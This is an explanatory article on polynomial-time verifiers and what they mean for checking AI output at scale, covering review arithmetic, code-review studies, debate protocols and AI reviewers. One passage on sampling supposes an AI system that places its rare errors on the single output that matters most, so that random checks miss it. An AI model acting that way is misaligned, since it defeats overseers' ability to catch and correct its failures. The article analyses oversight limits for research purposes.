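# Efficient verifiers: polynomial-time checking and the oversight of AI outputs

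## What is an efficient verifier?

An efficient verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed answer to a problem quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however hard the answer was to find. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 400-digit number may be beyond all the computers in the world, but any laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the number in well under a second.

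AI safety researchers adopted the idea because they face a similar problem, which they call scalable oversight. They need to supervise AI systems accurately on work that people cannot readily judge unaided, such as a long program or a new mathematical proof. In both fields, the *verifier* is the trusted but limited party that accepts or rejects a claimed answer, and it may be an algorithm, a person or a weaker AI model. The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that supplies the answer and evidence for it; in oversight, the prover is the AI under supervision. The evidence, written out as a string of symbols, is called a *certificate* or *witness*. How much of the mathematics still applies when the verifier is a person rather than an algorithm depends on the details of the definitions.

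### Problems and their size

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that ranges over an infinite family of inputs. For example, "given a whole number x, is x composite?" (that is, the product of two smaller whole numbers) is a decision problem, and "Is 8051 composite?" is a single instance of it. Complexity theorists study the whole family because any single instance can be solved trivially by a program that just prints the right answer. It only makes sense to ask how running time grows over a family of ever larger inputs.

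The input size, n, is the number of bits needed to write down the problem, not counting the certificate. For example, 8051 is 1111101110011 in binary, so n = 13. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes. By convention, theorists use the worst case, so T(n) is the largest number of steps on any input of size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if T(n) is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, writes this condition as $T(n) \le n^k + k$ for some fixed k and every n.

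It is natural to count a number's digits rather than use its value because a computer has to read the digits. The difference is large, since a short numeral can represent an enormous number. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a 60-digit binary numeral represents a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds.

Trial division shows why it matters whether the size of the problem is the value of x or its length in bits. This schoolbook method looks for a factor by dividing x by 2, 3, 4 and so on, until a number goes in evenly or the divisor passes the square root of x. For 8051, it finds the factor 83 after 82 divisions. If size meant the value of x, the method would look fast, since √x grows more slowly than x. But an n-bit number can be nearly as large as $2^n$, so the search may take about $2^{n/2}$ divisions. This is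 exponential time, since every two extra bits double that number. Multiplication by the school method takes only about one single-digit product for each pair of digits.

| Decimal digits in x | Trial divisions, at most about | Time at a billion divisions a second | Single-digit products to check two factors of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | a ten-millionth of a second | 4 |
| 8 | 10,000 | a hundred-thousandth of a second | 16 |
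| 20 | $10^{10}$ | 10 seconds | 100 |
| 40 | $10^{20}$ | about 3,000 years | 400 |
| 100 | $10^{50}$ | about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years | 2,500 |

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder. It needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit of the smaller number, so it is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits.

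### The verifier and its two guarantees

Fix a decision problem. A verifier for it is an algorithm V that takes two strings, the input x and a certificate y, and either accepts or rejects. It is an efficient verifier if it meets three conditions, where p is some fixed polynomial:

- **Time.** V(x, y) stops within p(n) steps, n being the size of x.
- **Completeness.** If the true answer for x is yes, then some certificate y of length at most p(n) makes V(x, y) accept.
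- **Soundness.** If the true answer for x is no, then V(x, y) rejects, whatever y may be.

In the language of oversight, an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and no dishonest prover can get a false one accepted. (Once a verifier may toss coins, soundness has to allow a small probability of error.)

For 8051, the prover submits the certificate 83 × 97. The verifier confirms that both numbers exceed 1, checks with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051, and accepts. The two factors take 14 bits, one more than the input. In general, two factors of an n-bit number never need more than n + 1 bits in total, so the certificate is always short. Because 8053 is prime, no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to it, so even a malicious prover with unlimited computing power cannot submit a certificate that the verifier would accept.

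Soundness requires the verifier to check that both factors exceed 1. Without this check, it would accept the certificate 1 × 8053, and a similar one for every other prime, because the multiplication is correct. Completeness and soundness are each useless alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

A rejection, on the other hand, shows only that the certificate was bad, and the claim may still be true. If the prover submits 80 × 100 as a factorization of 8051, the verifier rejects it, even though 8051 is composite. Completeness guarantees that every true claim has a certificate the verifier will accept, but it doesn't limit how long a prover may need to find one. Checking a certificate takes the same amount of work whether the prover spent ten years finding it or guessed it immediately.

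The class NP contains the decision problems that have an efficient verifier in this sense. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition that uses an imaginary machine able to guess. The machine guesses y, runs V, and answers yes if some guess makes V accept, so a successful guess is a certificate. P lies inside NP because a verifier for a problem in P can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

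In the factoring example, a verifier could answer the question "is x composite?" with no help, because the question is in P. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test in 2004 that determines whether a number is prime or composite without finding any factors. Finding the factors seems to be hard. Cook recasts that search as the yes-or-no question of whether, for given a and b, b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. Anyone with a fast way to answer such questions could find the smallest factor of b by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. This would take about as many questions as b has bits, or about thirteen for 8051.

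No one has published a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time, but it needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built. Social media posts in November 2026 falsely claimed that RSA, the encryption system whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring, had been broken, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, did improve the bound for deterministic algorithms (ones that make no random choices), proving that one can find the smallest prime factor of any n-bit number in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. For every k, however large, the time stays below some constant times $2^{n/k}$, whereas the best earlier deterministic bound was about $2^{n/5}$. The new bound grows more slowly than any true exponential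 but is still not polynomial.

Factoring records also show that finding factors is much harder than checking them. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026. The achievement was coordinating a great deal of computing capacity, and it involved no new algorithm. If the two factors have about 135 digits each, checking the result by long multiplication takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications.

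### Why the input sets the time limit

The time limit for an efficient verifier V depends only on n, the size of the input x. Allowing V to run in time polynomial in the combined length of x and the certificate y, with no cap on the length of y, would make the definition meaningless, even though it seems fair to give a verifier time to read whatever the prover supplies.

A prover could show that a 600-digit number is prime by submitting a complete log of trial division as its certificate, with one line per divisor and a nonzero remainder on each line. The verifier can check any line quickly, and its total time is roughly proportional to the length of the log, so the check is efficient by the relaxed standard. But the log has about $10^{300}$ lines, and checking it means redoing the entire computation. Although primality has better tests, any procedure that eventually outputs "yes" leaves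 a similar record, and under the relaxed standard that record would count as an efficient proof.

The relaxed standard even admits problems that no algorithm can solve. Cook points to the parallel with the semi-decidable problems of computability theory, an older subject that ignores running time. In a semi-decidable problem, x is a yes-instance exactly when some y, of any length, passes a computable check. One example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Yet every program that does stop has a "certificate", the transcript of its run, which anyone can check step by step. But no algorithm can compute in advance, from the length of the program, how long the transcript might be.

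When the time limit is polynomial in n, a verifier can read only polynomially many symbols of y, so the exponentially long log doesn't help it. Cook caps the certificate's length separately, but the time limit alone has the same effect. Similarly, an AI system might give its reviewer a full transcript of several months of computation. Even if every line is easy to check, checking the whole transcript may take as much work as the computation did.

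### How polynomial time became the standard

In complexity theory, "efficient" usually means running in polynomial time, a convention that doesn't follow from the word's everyday meaning. John von Neumann distinguished polynomial-time from exponential-time algorithms in 1953, but the convention dates from the mid-1960s, when Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds arrived at it through different approaches.

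Cobham wanted a theory of difficulty that did not depend on any particular machine. *An Overview of Computational Complexity* (Cook, 1983) recounts that Cobham asked whether multiplication is harder than addition, and thought the question unanswerable until someone had properly developed such a theory. He defined the class of functions that a computer can calculate in time polynomial in the length of the input, and observed that the class is the same whichever model of a computer one uses.

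In *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, published in 1965, Edmonds gave an algorithm for maximum matching, the problem of choosing as many links as possible in a network so that no two of them share a point. Trying every combination of links also solves the problem, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the network. Edmonds's algorithm needs at most on the order of $n^4$ steps for a network of n points. To explain why a faster method matters when a finite one already exists, he included a "digression" on the meaning of "efficient algorithm". He suggested "good" as a better word than "efficient" and argued that in practice the gap between algebraic (that is, polynomial) and exponential growth often matters more than the gap between finite and infinite. In a second paper that year, he informally described the class of problems later named NP, those for which a short certificate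 can establish a yes answer.

In course notes titled *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions*, Stephen Cook (1967) conjectured that polynomial time (P) is strictly weaker than nondeterministic polynomial time (NP). His 1971 paper introduced NP-completeness, the property of being a hardest problem in NP, and Leonid Levin independently arrived at a similar idea. A year after Cook's paper, Richard Karp named the classes P and NP and listed many practical problems that are NP-complete. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes the difference between the two classes as "easy to find" versus "easy to check".

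The standard has lasted partly because changing the machine doesn't change which algorithms meet it. A Turing machine, a theoretical model that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, can simulate a computer with ordinary random-access memory while at most cubing the running time. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on the computer therefore takes no more than about $n^6$ on the Turing machine, which is still polynomial. Under a rule such as "at most $n^2$ steps", whether an algorithm counted as efficient would have depended on the hardware.

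Composing two polynomials also gives a polynomial. If one procedure produces an output of length $n^3$, and a second takes $m^2$ steps on an input of length $m$, then running the second on the first's output takes $n^6$ steps, which is still polynomial in $n$. A verifier can therefore call other efficient procedures as subroutines, nested to any fixed depth, and remain efficient. Quadratic time lacks this property, since running one quadratic procedure on the output of another can take $n^4$ steps.

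These are mathematicians' reasons, and they leave out a good deal. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as polynomial, though Cook remarks that no computer could ever run it on an input of size 10. So does one that takes $2^{1000} \cdot n$ steps. Conversely, a running time of $2^{0.000001n}$ counts as exponential, yet at n = 1,000,000 it is only two steps, while $n^2$ is a trillion. Worst-case running times can also mislead, because some problems with terrible worst cases are easy to solve on the inputs people meet in practice. Edmonds warned at the start against letting a rigid criterion inhibit the development of useful algorithms that fail to meet it.

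In 1983, Cook responded to the worry about absurd exponents by arguing from experience that problems that arise naturally do not seem to require such long running times. Exceptions are conceivable, though. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a very broad range of questions about networks can be solved in time proportional to $n^3$, but the constant factors are so large that nobody can use the algorithms their method supplies.

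That experience comes from machines, which perform billions of steps a second. A human verifier can perform far fewer. Suppose a reviewer can only rule out contradictions in a 1,000-line specification by comparing every pair of lines. This method is quadratic, which is a low degree for a polynomial, but it requires 499,500 comparisons, or nearly 1,400 hours of work at ten seconds each.

### The classes around NP

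NP requires short certificates only for yes answers, while coNP is the class of problems in which a short certificate can establish a *no*. An example is deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A single assignment that makes it false refutes the claim. The obvious evidence for the claim is a table of all the assignments, and a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ of them. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but some problems belong to both, including factoring when it is posed as the question of whether a number has a divisor in a given range. For example, the answer is no for 8051 and divisors greater than 1 and smaller than 80, and the certificate is the complete factorisation 83 × 97, together with a quick test that each factor is prime.

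PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try the possible certificates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. A typical problem in PSPACE is whether Black can force a win from a given position in Go on an n × n board, under rules that end the game after $n^2$ rounds. The answer is yes if Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a further move, and so on until Black wins. The natural certificate is a complete strategy with an answer to every reply, since one winning line of play doesn't show that Black can force a win. Written out in full, such a strategy can be exponentially long.

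NEXP is NP with the limits on certificate length and verifier time raised from polynomial to exponential. One problem in NEXP concerns a network with $2^n$ points, described by a short program that computes whether any two given points are linked. The problem is to decide whether some route passes through every point exactly once. The program is a small input, but the obvious certificate, the route itself, has $2^n$ entries. Theorists have proved that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, whereas they only conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP. The hardest problems in NEXP, including this one, therefore have no efficient verifier in the sense defined here, however the prover compresses its evidence, although a verifier that can question its provers and toss coins may do better.

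## Why does oversight need checks that cost less than the work?

In complexity theory, the size of the problem limits how long a verifier may run. People who oversee AI systems instead have a fixed number of hours to divide among checks of everything the systems produce. The argument for quick checks starts from this limited time.

1. The output of AI systems grows faster than the hours that trusted people have for checking it.
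2. Decisions about how to train an AI system, and about whether to use what it produces, depend on judgements of its output.
3. An hour spent on one output is not available for another. If a check takes as long as the work, people can check only as much as they could have produced themselves.

Unless checking AI output takes much less effort than producing it, people will train and use AI systems when nobody has judged most of their output.

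The second premise follows from how developers train these systems. They reward some outputs over others, and a system learns whatever the rewards favour. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that training a system to behave as intended depends on people being able to give it an accurate reward signal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Misplaced commas in these documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But having experts read a whole contract to produce a single training label would be too expensive.

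In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue for the first premise with an economic model. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They add that fewer people may be able to check the work, because people become experts by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. Their argument is theoretical, but companies have begun to measure the same pressure in code review.

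The argument shows that oversight needs checks that take less effort than doing the work, but it gives no reason to think that such a check exists for any particular kind of work.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a day, each of which would take an expert 8 hours to redo. The company has 100 reviewers who each work 8 hours a day, or 800 hours in total. They can check 100 outputs a day (1%) by redoing the work, or 9,600 (96%) if each check takes five minutes.

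If each check takes c hours, H hours of checking cover a share H/(cN) of N outputs. Covering every output requires that each check take at most H/N hours, which is 4.8 minutes in this example. If output doubles and the staff stays the same size, the limit drops to 2.4 minutes, and the five-minute check covers only 48% of outputs. A check that is fast enough now may therefore become too slow as output grows.

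Redoing 1% of the work is still useful if the reviewers choose their 100 outputs at random. What they find depends on how common the faults are.

| Faulty outputs among the 10,000 | Chance that a random 100 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | more than 99% |
| 100 | about 64% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

The reviewers will almost certainly find a fault that appears in one output in twenty on the first day, but a single disastrous output has a 99% chance of getting past them. If the systems produce one disastrous output every day, an average of 99 will get through before the reviewers pick one to check.

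The five-minute checks would reach the disastrous output 96% of the time, though the reviewer also has to recognise it. If a quick check notices only half of such faults, the chance of catching it is 48%, still far better than 1%. But false alarms can use up the time saved. Suppose the quick check wrongly flags one good output in a hundred, and reviewers settle each flag by redoing the work. The 96 flags then take 768 hours, nearly the whole day's budget. A quick check therefore needs soundness to stop the disasters and completeness so that reviewers don't have to redo good work.

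### Why polynomial time is not enough

The definition of an efficient verifier doesn't guarantee that checking takes fewer steps than the work, since a verifier for a problem in P may redo the work. The check can even take more steps. If the work takes n² steps and the check takes n³, both run in polynomial time, but at n = 1,000 the work takes a million steps and the check takes a billion.

The polynomial-time definition of an efficient verifier is more useful for problems like factoring, where finding an answer seems to take more than polynomial time. Any polynomial-time check then takes fewer steps than the search once the numbers are large enough. Much of the work people give to AI systems can itself be done in a manageable number of steps, so a polynomial-time check isn't guaranteed to take fewer steps than the work.

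In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) address this problem for a weak device that hands a computation to an untrusted server. They want verification to be "considerably faster than computing", so they aim for a verifier whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the input, and only very slowly (as a power of the logarithm) with the length of the computation.

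Even this stricter standard only describes how checking time grows with the size of the problem, and a method whose time grows slowly can still be slower at the sizes people use. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, compared several systems from the early 2010s that check outsourced computations. One test was multiplying two 128 × 128 tables of numbers. As the tables get wider, checking time grows with the square of the width and standard multiplication time grows with the cube, so checking is eventually faster. At width 128, ordinary multiplication took 3.5 milliseconds, and every system needed longer than that just to check the answer. Some systems also took a long time to set up, and two of the more general ones had to check thousands of multiplications before they saved any time, even compared with a slower, exact method of multiplying that took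 103 milliseconds.

The useful comparison for oversight is therefore between the resources needed to check a particular piece of work and those needed to do it, at realistic sizes and with the set-up included.

### Three costs to keep apart

A check uses several resources, and the amount of one can rise while another falls. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure three of them separately in their definition of a debate protocol, in which two provers argue for opposing answers before a weaker verifier. The three are the provers' running time, the verifier's running time, and the number of questions the verifier puts to an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement.

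The verifier's computing time and the number of human judgements need to be counted separately. A computer can read a contract of 5,000 sentences in a fraction of a second, but a lawyer who spends 30 seconds judging each sentence needs almost 42 hours. A protocol that asks the lawyer about only a few sentences, however long the contract, saves nearly all of that time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues design debates with this aim. Counting questions can be misleading if the questions are long, because a lawyer asked only "Is this whole contract sound?" still has to judge every sentence.

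The provers in this setup can also consult human judgement, but a trained model answers their questions by predicting what a person would say. Only the verifier's questions go to real people, so the human time needed for training depends only on those questions.

Third, the honest prover must do extra work to produce evidence. Early interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover, allowed the prover unlimited computing power. In the systems that Walfish and Blumberg tested, proving that a computation was correct typically took several orders of magnitude more work than running it. If an AI company had to spend a thousand times as much on proving an output correct as on producing it, the company would have a strong reason to skip the proof. In a debate, a liar could also win whenever the truth took too long to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the honest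 prover win with a limited running time, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

Programmers make a similar trade when they spend time explaining and testing their code to save a colleague time reviewing it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about code written by AI. They distinguish correct changes from "reviewable" ones, which come with enough explanation, evidence and human accountability for a reviewer to work productively. A correct change can still be hard to review if its author leaves out the reasons or the tests, because the reviewer then has to reconstruct them.

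### Measurements from code review

Code review is a good place to test whether output outgrows checking, because software companies record both. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a *pull request*, and colleagues read the proposed change before anyone merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same over those months.

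At one company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The way the company reviewed code also changed.

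| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total volume also roughly tripled, the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

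He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a large increase in obvious faults, but it provides little evidence about rare, serious ones, since programmers only undo a change after someone notices a problem. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools, and its review figures don't isolate what caused the shift.

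Reviewers at a much larger software company reported similar strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 of the company's developers and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Among developers whose careers began before AI-assisted programming, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Also, 47% said that they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said that they did so less often. One interviewee said of developers who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The median respondent already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, which left limited room to absorb a doubled load. But only 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

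AI output is straining other kinds of checking too. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after low-quality AI-written reports had taken up much of their attention. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle.

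### Is sampling with penalties enough?

Tax offices and traffic police check only a small share of cases and rely on penalties to deter other violations. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) models a kind of program checker on the highway patrol. These checkers must run in much less time than it would take to read the whole input and output, and they establish that an output is "reasonably correct". This may be too weak for a contract, because a contract with one misplaced comma is still reasonably correct, even if the comma changes its meaning.

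Penalties can make up for a low rate of inspection. If reviewers check 1% of outputs, the expected penalty outweighs the gain from cheating once the penalty is more than 100 times that gain. For an AI system in training, the penalty is a low reward, and developers can shape the system's usual behaviour without grading everything it does. Buhl and colleagues argue that this kind of training might be sufficient in low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage before further training corrects the system. Sampling suits much ordinary work for the same reason.

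Checking a random sample works badly when one output can do serious harm, since a penalty that arrives afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The faults may not fall at random, either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its alignment team's research agenda that mathematical guarantees about trained systems usually promise a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small error rate ε. The worst case for safety is a system that can choose where those errors go. With 10,000 outputs a day and an ε of 0.01%, such a system could fail once a day and save that failure for the output that mattered most. A random sample of 1% would miss that output 99 times in 100.

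Reviewers could do better by sampling the riskiest outputs more heavily. But they would first need to sort all 10,000 outputs by risk, and that sorting would itself be a check that has to take very little effort.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI reviewers are cheap, and a company can add more as output grows, but the evidence on cost is less encouraging than their low price suggests. Anyone who proposes them accepts that checks must be cheap, and the dispute is then about how reliably models judge other models' work.

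GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used its gradual adoption as a natural experiment. They studied maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests) a project accepts. Across 3,937 projects, they compared 689 maintainers who began using the AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more review comments on each one. Xu and colleagues suggest that instant feedback encourages people to submit more. The increase in pull requests from human accounts faded after the first month and later reversed, but the increase from automated accounts lasted. A person still made the final decision on every pull request, so the study doesn't show what would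 happen if AI reviewers made it instead.

The survey by Newman and colleagues offers similar evidence. Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing better and faster, yet those who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the survey can't show that the tools fail to help.

Adding AI reviewers brings less protection than adding the same number of independent checks. Walfish and Blumberg point out that repeating a computation on several machines catches errors only if the machines fail independently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for human reviewers. If AI reviewers also overlook the same faults, a second one will often approve what the first one missed.

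### Can people judge the work by its results?

For some work, nobody needs to examine how the AI system reached its answer. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. No person could have told it which moves were best, but a computer can easily determine who has won a finished game, and that was enough to train it. The result works as an easy check on AlphaZero's play because games end quickly, the rules determine the winner exactly, and a loss harms nobody.

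A contract has none of these advantages. Its result may arrive years later in a courtroom, where a judge must still interpret the disputed passage, and by then the parties have already borne the loss. Results that arrive quickly can also leave out what matters. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by counting merged pull requests. The count showed that output had doubled, but not that people had stopped reading nearly a third of the code changes.

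## Is checking always easier than producing?

Scoring a finished game of Go is easier than finding a winning move, and multiplying two factors is easier than finding them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. His examples outside mathematics include spectators who can tell which side is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers who compare phones they could never build. If he is right, people could hand even alignment research to AI systems and judge the results.

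Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends a similar claim with examples from ordinary work. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. A customer can tell that a program is useful without knowing how to write it.

Leike's mathematical example was the widespread belief that P and NP are different classes. This is the most precise part of the argument that checking is generally easier than producing, but it supports only a weaker claim.

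### What P ≠ NP says about the gap

The standard test problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true", and is met if at least one of them holds. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list. The obvious way to find one that works is to try all $2^n$ assignments, which for 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years at a billion assignments a second.

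3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. We could also use the algorithm to find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. We set the first variable to true and run the algorithm to check whether the remaining conditions can still all hold. If they can't, we set the variable to false. Repeating this for each variable in turn gives all n variables a value after about n runs.

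If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT on every input, but the conjecture doesn't determine how much longer solving takes than checking. A running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ is more than polynomial, yet for 100 variables it comes to about five hours at a billion steps a second. Trying all $2^{100}$ assignments at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The conjecture is consistent with either running time. It is also consistent with most inputs being easy, and it has no bearing on problems that are already in P.

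If P = NP, finding an answer to any problem in NP would take polynomial time, but if that time grew as $n^{100}$, finding an answer would still be far harder in practice than checking one. A fast algorithm could find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch. Complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prizes, because it would solve the other six problems too.

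A fast algorithm for NP would also help the overseer. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether any input of up to 1,000 characters makes a short, fast program crash. A crashing input is an easily checked certificate for yes, but there is no obvious short certificate for no. With the algorithm, the reviewer could settle the question either way without help from a prover. P = NP would therefore close the gap between producing and checking by making answers easy to find, without making checking harder.

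### The refuted hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured how large the gap is. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. If c were 1/10, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions with more than three alternatives. Under this hypothesis, as the conditions get longer, the running time of the best possible algorithm approaches the $2^n$ steps of exhaustive search.

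Theorists used both hypotheses to estimate how hard other problems are. One such problem is finding a clique, a group of k people in a network who all know each other. To check a proposed group of ten, a verifier looks at 45 pairs. To search every group of ten among 1,000 people, an algorithm would have to go through about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups. If ETH is true, no algorithm can do fundamentally better than this kind of search as k grows.

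On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted ETH. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables and m conditions, the algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The first factor is polynomial. In the second, the exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. So for any $c > 0$, the running time is below $2^{cn}$ once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH. The same bound holds for conditions of any fixed length, so SETH is false as well. The algorithm also counts the assignments that meet all the conditions.

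Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, and its algorithm counts the solutions too. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies released proofs that a computer can check line by line. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary refutation of only 18 pages, as the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

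P versus NP is still open, since the new running time is far from polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about $2^{n^c}$ steps. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't refute this conjecture, because its exponent grows faster than $n^c$ for every such c. If c were 1/2, the hardest instances with 10,000 variables could still take around $2^{100}$ steps.

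The algorithm also gives no speedup for many other problems in NP. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for it take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, and those for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through n cities, take about $2^n$. Fortnow points out in *Computational Complexity* that rewriting these problems as 3-SAT creates too many new variables. For example, adding up n numbers of n bits each takes around n² variables, because every partial sum needs variables for its bits. An algorithm that takes slightly less than $2^{n^2}$ steps doesn't help with a problem that can already be solved in $2^{n/2}$. However, *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of other OpenAI results, lists a Subset Sum algorithm that takes $2^{0.49n}$ steps. For 100 numbers, ignoring constant factors, this halves the work.

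The refutation also weakens a common kind of evidence for large gaps, namely that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Gasarch gave this as one of two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, in a draft he wrote about two years earlier and published after the results came out. His other reason, which he found more convincing, was that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP at once. He regretted having no similar reason to believe ETH or two other popular conjectures about running times, all three of which AI models later refuted.

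One of the others concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. A verifier can check a proposed triple with two additions, but theorists believed that no algorithm could find one in substantially fewer than n² steps. Anthropic's algorithm takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. The long failure to find a faster method was poor evidence that none existed. This should lower anyone's confidence that the gap between checking and finding has a particular size, though Gasarch's second reason for thinking that P ≠ NP still stands.

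### Asymptotic gaps and practical ones

The 3SUM result refutes the conjecture but gives hardly any speedup. If the constant factors are equal, $n^{1.9992}$ is half of $n^2$ only when the list has $2^{1250}$ numbers. The 3-SAT bound also improves very slowly. If we ignore its hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, log log n and the square root of log n both equal 4 at 65,536 variables, so the exponent is n, the same as for exhaustive search. The exponent falls to n/2 only when the number of variables reaches $2^{256}$, a 78-digit number.

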